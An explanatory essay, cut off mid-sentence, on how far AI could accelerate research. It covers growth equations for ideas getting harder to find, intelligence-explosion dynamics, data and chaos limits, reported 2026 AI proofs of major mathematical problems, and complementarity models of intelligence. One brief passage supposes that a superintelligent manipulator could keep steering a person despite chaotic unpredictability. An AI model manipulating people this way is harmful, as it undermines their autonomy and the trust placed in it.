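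Even a real decline in disruption scores would be weak evidence that discoveries are harder to make. Papers have much longer reference lists than they did in 1945, so later papers are more likely to cite at least one of a given paper's references, which alone lowers its score. The original study's finding that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant for decades, while the total number of papers grew enormously, is less disputed and probably more useful here. It resembles the pattern in chips and crops, where much more research produced about the same rate of progress.

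### An equation for harder ideas

Charles Jones had put this pattern into an equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how much each of them gets done. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is less than 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas, partly because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.

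Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays constant, g falls as A rises. To hold g steady, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. A quantity raised to a power grows at that power times its own growth rate, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times g. This means that

growth rate of L = βg/λ

For example, if β is 2 and λ is 1, the economy needs 4 percent more researchers every year to keep growing by 2 percent.

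The equation also helps with the dispute about chips. If λ is 1, an 18-fold fall in research productivity during a millionfold increase in transistors means that β is about 0.2, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research effort than the last. With the same β, the number of transistors each researcher added rose more than 60,000-fold. Both figures that Guzey and colleagues compare are therefore consistent with one fairly mild rate of increasing difficulty.

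Diminishing returns to research look much steeper in the US economy as a whole. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, while total factor productivity grew by roughly 2 percent or less, so β/λ was probably above 2. With that ratio, and if λ is 1, each doubling of productivity takes at least four times as much research effort as the one before.

### What machine researchers change

Chip companies took 43 years to increase their research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with artificial researchers could increase their number about twentyfold within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Machines would also avoid most of the burden of knowledge, because their owners can copy a machine that has already learned a field.

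A single increase of this kind wouldn't achieve much if Rescher is right. When each discovery takes twice as much effort as the last, multiplying total effort by 18 yields only about four more discoveries. The number of researchers has to keep growing, and Thorstad doubts that AI can sustain that growth for long. He expects that ideas will get harder to find, that progress will run into physical limits, and that any part of AI research that can't be sped up will hold back the rest. Riley Harris, summarizing Thorstad's paper, adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

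This last argument is weaker than it looks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, so a steady rise in ratings means an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for measuring intelligence, so it's unclear whether chess programs have improved slowly or quickly.

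Ord also explains how Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) combine Jones's equation with a workforce of machines. They assume that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A stand for how efficiently those systems use computing power. If C is the amount of computing power, the amount of research labour is

L = CA

because doubling the efficiency lets twice as many artificial researchers run on the same computers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

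dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Ideas still get harder to find in this model, but each gain in efficiency also adds researchers. Even with a fixed supply of computers, growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into about five years and four months. If β is 1.1 instead, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last.

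One commenter on Harris's summary objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful tasks and people can spend the proceeds on more AI. A reply pointed out that diminishing returns are only one of Thorstad's five reasons, and that he asks for a strong argument to overcome them. The objection shows that ideas getting harder to find isn't enough to rule out an explosion, but the equation doesn't determine whether λ is greater than β in AI research. If AI research resembles chips, with β/λ around 0.2, growth would accelerate, and if it resembles the whole US economy, it would not. The model also leaves out experiments that more computing power wouldn't speed up.

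Ord's own contribution is to account for how long the feedback takes. The equation assumes every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be extremely fast but never reach infinity. For example, suppose each generation adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. But in a continuous model, the same rule reaches infinity in a finite time.

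Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if they get shorter quickly enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many would be complete after four years. If they instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. A system can rewrite some of the software around itself in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once generations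 couldn't get shorter, and finally level off. It might level off at the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

This supports part of Thorstad's argument, since it makes growth to infinity much harder to defend, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. Ord also warns that early measurements can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has reached yet. Even if monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, that wouldn't show that it was heading for infinity.

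### Speed and ceilings

Human research effort can't grow by 4 percent a year for ever, because eventually everyone who could be a researcher would be one. So without AI, the evidence favours sceptics about the speed of progress. AI could make research labour grow much faster than it ever has, at least for a while. Ord notes that research running ten times faster, even without an intelligence explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

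Ideas getting harder to find is not evidence of a ceiling, though. If the number of researchers in Jones's equation stays constant, A still grows forever, although each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Rescher likewise expected science to slow down without ever being complete. Work can also get easier as it nears a ceiling, as a jigsaw puzzle does when fewer pieces are left to try.

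Computer chips have a foreseeable physical limit. If each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip continued to take 15 percent more effort than the last, a thousandfold increase in total effort would produce about fifty more doublings. A chip would then need more transistors than it has atoms, a limit that nobody could have inferred from research budgets.

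## What reasoning can find without new experiments

Jones's equation leaves out experiments, which hardly matters for mathematics. In most other sciences, researchers sooner or later need data that nobody has collected.

### Two views of how much data a mind needs

The best-known case for needing very little data is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit. After about a month and a half people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid, and the signal stops for ten years. By the time a second grid arrives, physicists have guessed that the first might show objects in five-dimensional space. From the third grid they learn how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly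 as they expect.

Yudkowsky argues that people waste most of the information their senses give them. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would need at least three frames, because two give only the apple's speed and the third gives its acceleration.

He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so picking out one theory from a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, far more than this minimum, but most of them are redundant or have nothing to do with gravity. A million frames of a white wall, for example, would be nearly useless.

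Kelly takes almost the opposite view in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, published in The Technium. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading every published paper and thinking, because many of the necessary facts aren't in the papers. Finding those facts requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly (2017) also lists five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI that he thinks have no supporting evidence, including that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

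Kelly adds that science needs imagination, persistence and intuition as well as intelligence. This point is weaker, because a system that lacked all three could hardly outperform large groups of experts, and so wouldn't be a superintelligence.

In real cases, reasoning from published results tends to produce ideas that still need to be tested. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson concluded from these papers that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some of them.

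AlphaFold went much further. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over roughly fifty years, and it then predicted some 200 million more, many of them accurately enough to be useful. AlphaFold needed those measurements first, as Kelly could point out, but until it worked, nobody could be sure that they contained enough information to predict the other structures.

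### When the same data fit two theories

Even excellent data can leave a superintelligence stuck if more than one theory fits them. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying slightly from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Either the law was wrong or an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed it was a planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position, on his first night of looking. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit didn't fit the law either, and again he proposed an unknown planet. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. This time the law was wrong, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity in 1915.

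A superintelligence in 1859 might well have thought of general relativity, since Bernhard Riemann had described the kind of geometry it uses five years earlier. It would also have had good reason to take the theory seriously, because it accounts for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit without any adjustable numbers. But an unseen planet of the right mass could also have caused the shift, and someone had to look near the Sun to rule that out.

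The same thing happens in Yudkowsky's story. His scientists end up with two theories of the first grid. In one, the grid shows objects in five dimensions, and in the other it is a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes according to the cells around it. A civilisation full of Einsteins spends years failing to decide between them, until the first 128 bits of the second grid settle the question in about two minutes.

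The apple is a harder case than the grids. A computational physicist argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that Yudkowsky's claim is wrong, or at least misleading, and a rough calculation supports this. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about a centimetre further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for that extra centimetre differ by less than one part in a billion. That difference is much smaller than an atom, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The three frames therefore give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

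Yudkowsky said only that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps without preferring it. Having the right theory on the list of candidates is an advantage, because scientists often get stuck when they lack the right idea. But the less data there is, the more theories fit, and the list may be enormous. Yudkowsky has also rejected some of the evidence that readers offered for his claim. In a 2009 discussion, *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, one reader complained that the makers of a program that finds physical laws had told it to look for conserved quantities. Yudkowsky agreed that the program didn't support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

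### How far ahead anyone can predict a pinball

Sometimes nobody can collect the data that would be needed. Chaos is the clearest example, because forecasts lengthen only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors grow at a rate λ, making the first measurement a million times more precise adds

ln(1,000,000)/λ ≈ 14/λ

to the length of the forecast, however precise the measurement was before.

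A pinball machine shows how quickly an error the size of an atom becomes a visible one. Suppose a ball bounces between round bumpers. If its path is off by a distance δ when it hits one, the bumper's curved surface sends it off at an angle that is wrong by about 2δ/R, where R is the radius of the bumper plus that of the ball. By the time it has travelled a distance L to the next bumper, the error has grown to about

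δ(1 + 2L/R)

If L is 10 centimetres and R is 5, each bounce multiplies the error by five. Someone who knew the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would be wrong by more than 2 centimetres after 12 bounces. After 13, they couldn't tell which bumper the ball would hit next. A measurement a million times more precise would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone strictly limits any forecast to little more than twenty bounces.

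According to AI Impacts, weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. A limit like this can still leave room for better forecasts. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its program GenCast, which learned from past weather records, had beaten the leading conventional system on 97 percent of the measures tested, for forecasts of up to 15 days.

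AI Impacts also thinks it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. That seems right if the manipulator has to fix a plan in advance. But a manipulator who can keep talking to someone can adjust along the way, as a good pinball player watches the ball and uses the flippers instead of predicting 13 bounces. Each new observation lets them start the forecast again, so a limit on prediction puts a much weaker limit on control.

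### An accelerator 2,500 light years around

Particle physicists want to know what happens at the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts, where they expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong. The world's most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, was designed for collisions at 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts. The Planck energy is nearly 900 trillion times higher.

In a circular accelerator, magnets bend the protons' path, and faster protons are harder to bend. The highest energy each proton can reach is about

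E ≈ 0.3 B R

where E is in billions of electronvolts, B is the strength of the magnets in teslas and R is the radius of the bend in metres. With magnets of the same strength, the ring has to grow in proportion to the energy. Scaling up the collider's 27 kilometres gives a ring about 2,500 light years around, and each proton would need 2,500 years to complete a lap. Even this is optimistic, because protons radiate energy as they go round a bend, and at such energies they would lose it far faster than the machine could replace it.

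A better design would help, but not nearly enough. Physicists can also accelerate particles in a straight line with waves in ionised gas, and in 2007 a group in California reached about 50 billion volts per metre that way. At that rate, a machine that reached the Planck energy would still be about 25 light years long.

When an accelerator can't test a theory, physicists can sometimes test it another way. Some theories of quantum gravity predict that higher-energy light travels slightly slower, which could add up to a measurable delay over a long enough distance. In 2009 researchers using NASA's Fermi telescope reported on a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. One of its most energetic photons arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which ruled out the simplest of these theories. This method can't test theories that predict no such delay.

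### Catching a single graviton

If gravity obeys quantum mechanics, gravitational waves should consist of gravitons, much as light consists of photons. In 2006 Tony Rothman and Stephen Boughn calculated that a perfect detector as heavy as Jupiter, in close orbit around a neutron star, would catch about one graviton every ten years. It would also catch far more neutrinos, and a shield thick enough to stop them would collapse into a black hole.

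Freeman Dyson later considered LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015. He estimated that the weakest wave it could detect contains at least 3 × 10³⁷ gravitons. To detect a single graviton by the same method, LIGO would need mirrors so heavy that they too would collapse into a black hole. Dyson suspected that nobody could ever detect a graviton, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

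In 2024 Germain Tobar and colleagues proposed a laboratory experiment to detect a single graviton. They would cool a two-tonne metal bar until it vibrated as little as quantum mechanics allows, then monitor it until a strong gravitational wave passed. Such a wave contains so many gravitons that the bar has a reasonable chance of absorbing exactly one, which would raise the energy of its vibration by a single step. If LIGO recorded a matching wave at the moment of the step, a graviton would be the likely cause.

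Nobody has yet observed single steps of energy in anything as heavy as the bar. Even if the experiment detected them, gravitons wouldn't be the only possible explanation, because a bar that obeys quantum mechanics could absorb energy in steps from a wave that doesn't consist of gravitons. Physicists showed in the 1960s that the same is true of the photoelectric effect, which Einstein had explained with photons. The proposal makes an important experiment far easier, but the result wouldn't quite prove that gravity obeys quantum mechanics.

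### A formula that fits in one post

In 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone can check another result, from July, by hand.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in its general form in 1939, concerns maps that move each point of a space to another point using polynomials, formulas made only by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Keller asked whether a map with the same nonzero determinant everywhere must have an inverse that is also made of polynomials. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable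 5 had found. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it as

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since the three points have the same image, the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false.

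According to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Within four days, David Speyer had explained it geometrically, using the lines that touch a curve. Gao then built further counterexamples in every dimension above two (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026). The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

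In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg argues that we learn almost nothing from the counterexample, since there are many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. But no machine could have checked them all. Maps of this size have 239 coefficients, and even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ maps to try. Claude must have narrowed the search a great deal. People could have found the answer with pen and paper since 1939, which makes it one of the best examples of an overlooked discovery.

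### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and f any outside force per unit of mass. The viscosity term smooths out differences in speed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether it always does so fast enough to stop a smooth flow from developing a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

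On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found such a case. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), a smooth force sets a still fluid moving, until a vortex spirals inwards and spins ever faster as its core shrinks. OpenAI had set the model to work on all six unsolved problems on 1 September. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached an answer after about 88 hours. The computing for the Navier–Stokes work cost millions of dollars.

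OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. This persuaded mathematicians that the result is probably correct, but few of them have learned much from the 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it was very hard to extract any human understanding from it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports Hansen's view that the code solves the problem, but by a different argument.

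It's less clear how much the model did by itself. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their Codex sessions helped improve its models. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal, told NPR that everyone had expected this prize problem to be the next one solved. So the proof shows that AI can finish a very hard problem, but it is weaker evidence that AI can solve problems nobody is close to solving.

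### Hundreds of manuscripts and a million lines of code

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for each group of results, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and it revised 14 others. Many of the proofs exist in Lean, but nobody outside the company has checked most of the results.

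On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any computer program can solve certain logic puzzles. If the disproof is correct, a limit that many computer scientists had long assumed was real does not hold.

Another was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, makes mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists appointed by OpenAI checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code prove the right statement, and accepted the proof on 10 November. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI hadn't released. The proof extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that if there had been ten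 Balabans, people would have finished the work by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, this problem needed only more good thinking. But he doubts that the proof will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. They might learn more from the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, but Witten thinks a solution is probably far off.

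### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a way of extending it to values of s for which the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below a large number x never differs from a standard estimate by more than roughly √x · ln x.

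The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false result, provided standard set theory is sound. Two independent tools also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis itself and not some similar statement. This check matters because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

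Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute won't consider awarding its prize until at least two years after publication. Alpöge chose the general approach and spent about six weeks on the project with Claude. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he hasn't yet mastered all of the argument.

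On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a Navier–Stokes result without any outside force. If correct, it would be stronger than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted on 25 November that they hadn't yet released a numerical calculation the proof depends on. Nobody outside the team had confirmed the result by then.

These results are strong evidence that physical law, missing data and resources, and danger are not the only limits, because some of the most famous open problems in mathematics needed only more thought and some money for computing. The results don't show that solving such problems changes much outside mathematics. For example, many published theorems already assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof will only remove that assumption.

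### Results from the laboratory

AI has had less success in laboratory science, where its contribution is also harder to identify. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery began with years of laboratory work, and outsiders can't easily tell how much Claude added.

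A similar question arose in 2025 over Google's "AI co-scientist". In two days it proposed the same explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had taken years to reach and hadn't yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to one of the team's earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer. Even so, a tool that can combine published findings in two days would be useful to almost any laboratory.

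Automated laboratories let an AI system test its own ideas. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The lab's software had identified the products from X-ray patterns, but the same pattern can fit both an ordered crystal and a disordered one, and these measurements didn't show which the lab had made.

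In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more practical success. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. After six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost by 40 percent. The companies measured the saving themselves, and it came from improving an existing process, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can discover something fundamental.

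AI systems can also fail at research that doesn't need a laboratory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers in machine learning, where researchers do most experiments on computers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the systems have improved since July. Still, the rejections suggest that agents can choose the wrong tests or misjudge what the results mean even when experiments are easy to run.

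Mathematics differs from laboratory work partly in how quickly results can be checked. OpenAI took 17 hours to write its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and check it. In the protein experiment, GPT-5 could order thousands of reactions at once, but it had to wait for the results of each round before it could plan the next. Six rounds are quick when a reaction takes hours, but in a study of ageing in mice, where one round might take two years, six rounds would take 12 years.

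## Intelligence as one input among several

A study of ageing in mice needs mice as well as ideas. Economists call such inputs complements because each needs the other to be useful. If the number of mice stays the same, more ideas eventually stop helping.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea of marginal returns to AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking in the same way how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

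He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would limit what they could do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
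- **Complexity.** Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.
- **People.** Laws, habits and misplaced fears hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical law.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei therefore accepts most of the sceptics' second premise but rejects the third. He thinks intelligence will gradually work around all of these limits except physical law. A superintelligence couldn't make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a test on cells in a dish that answers the same question sooner. It could also help build a bigger particle accelerator or improve the way doctors run clinical trials.

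Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a lot more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also began as small projects that nobody thought promising, so money probably wasn't the main obstacle.

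Amodei also argues that people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. He points to CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. They spent much of that time working out what it was. Japanese researchers came across the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for until Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, searched databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched that of viruses. He published the match in 2005, after several journals had rejected it. A superintelligence would be very good at such searches, but other scientists had to sequence the viruses first. More intelligence might have saved several years, though probably not all 25.

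Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings, laws and institutions get in the way more than Amodei believes. Neither has measured how quickly intelligence can work around such obstacles, and Amodei says his predictions are guesses.

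### A model with two inputs

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, express a similar idea as an equation. Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu an economist, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published their paper. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs bodies or machines on the spot. Surgery counts as physical, however much thought it takes. If I is the output of intelligence work and P the output of physical work, the output of the whole economy is

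Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number τ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of physical work. The number ρ, which is less than 1, describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When τ is 0.5 and ρ is −1, the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

A workshop that spends half a day designing each chair and then half a day building it makes one chair a day. If designing becomes twice as fast, each chair takes three quarters of a day, so output rises to 1.33 chairs a day. If designing becomes ten times as fast, output rises to 1.82, and at a hundred times it reaches 1.98. Even if designing took no time, building would still take half a day, so unlimited intelligence could at most double output.

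Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. It happens whenever ρ is negative, and the most that unlimited intelligence can produce is then

τ^(1/ρ) × P

In their main scenario τ is 0.2 and ρ is −0.67, so output can rise about elevenfold. But they had no direct measurement of ρ, so they used an estimate of how easily machines replace workers in American factories. They chose τ to illustrate a possible path for wages.

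The gain in output from raising I depends heavily on ρ. The table shows the factor by which output rises as I increases from 1, with τ at 0.2 and P fixed at 1. Kording and Marinescu use all four values of ρ in their simulations.

| ρ | Intelligence × 10 | × 100 | × 1 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |
| −0.67 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 11 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 6.0 | 33 | 9,300 | 9.8 million |
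| 0.25 | 6.9 | 56 | 420,000 | no limit |

A limit of 9.8 million times present output would have little practical importance. When ρ is positive, there is no limit, because intelligence can replace physical work instead of merely making it more efficient. On a small scale, a video call can replace a flight, and a computer simulation can replace a wind tunnel test. Better AI may make such replacements more common, in which case ρ would rise with intelligence. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording calls the ease of replacement the key parameter that nobody is measuring.

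Kording and Marinescu have some evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Computers became vastly cheaper and faster, but information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time, though these were early chatbots. They also cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed children with IQs above 140 and found that many had only ordinary success. He had tested and rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low, but this may only mean that IQ tests measure scientific ability poorly. The evidence from computers is the most persuasive because computing power increased so much, though most of those computers couldn't design an experiment or run a company.

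### When machines build more machines

The workshop's output can only double because its capacity to build chairs is fixed, but a real owner could buy more tools. Suppose that intelligence is unlimited, so output is twice physical capacity, and that a tenth of each year's output is invested in new capacity, with each unit invested adding one unit of capacity. Capacity then grows by 20 percent a year, and after 20 years output is about 38 times as large. If intelligence had only kept pace with physical capacity, growth would have been 10 percent a year and output would be about 7 times as large. Unlimited intelligence therefore doubles the growth rate, and the gap in output between the two cases keeps widening.

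This example ignores wear and scarce materials. It also assumes that machines can do the physical work, since otherwise the workshop would run out of people to use the tools. Kording and Marinescu assume that machines mostly can't do this work cheaply enough. After inflation, the price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. By comparison, the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months.

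A reader of Kording's article replied that robots may be held back more by a lack of intelligence than by their hardware, in which case robots would improve almost as quickly as AI. Stanford researchers provided some support for this in 2024, when they cooked a meal by remotely controlling a two-armed robot that could do only some of the steps by itself. This showed that the robot's arms were good enough, at least for cooking. Kording and Marinescu accept that robots could one day replace people in much physical work, and suggest that their model would then apply to whatever work still needed people. If no such work remained, growth would depend on how quickly machines could build factories, mines and power stations.

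### Whether intelligence itself has a maximum

Kording and Marinescu let intelligence grow without limit and ask how much it would produce. Chollet makes the stronger claim that intelligence itself can't rise much further. In posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

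Some tasks clearly have such a maximum. When players guess a number by asking yes-or-no questions, even a superintelligence couldn't reliably beat halving the remaining range each time, and a child can learn to do that. For other tasks, such as designing drugs, nobody knows the best possible method, so it's hard to say how far short of it people fall. Chollet accepts that even smart people haven't quite reached the maximum.

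The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from chance and no amount of skill would remove it.

Forecasting shows how this works. Suppose an event has a probability q, a forecaster gives it a probability p, and the penalty is the square of the difference between p and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is

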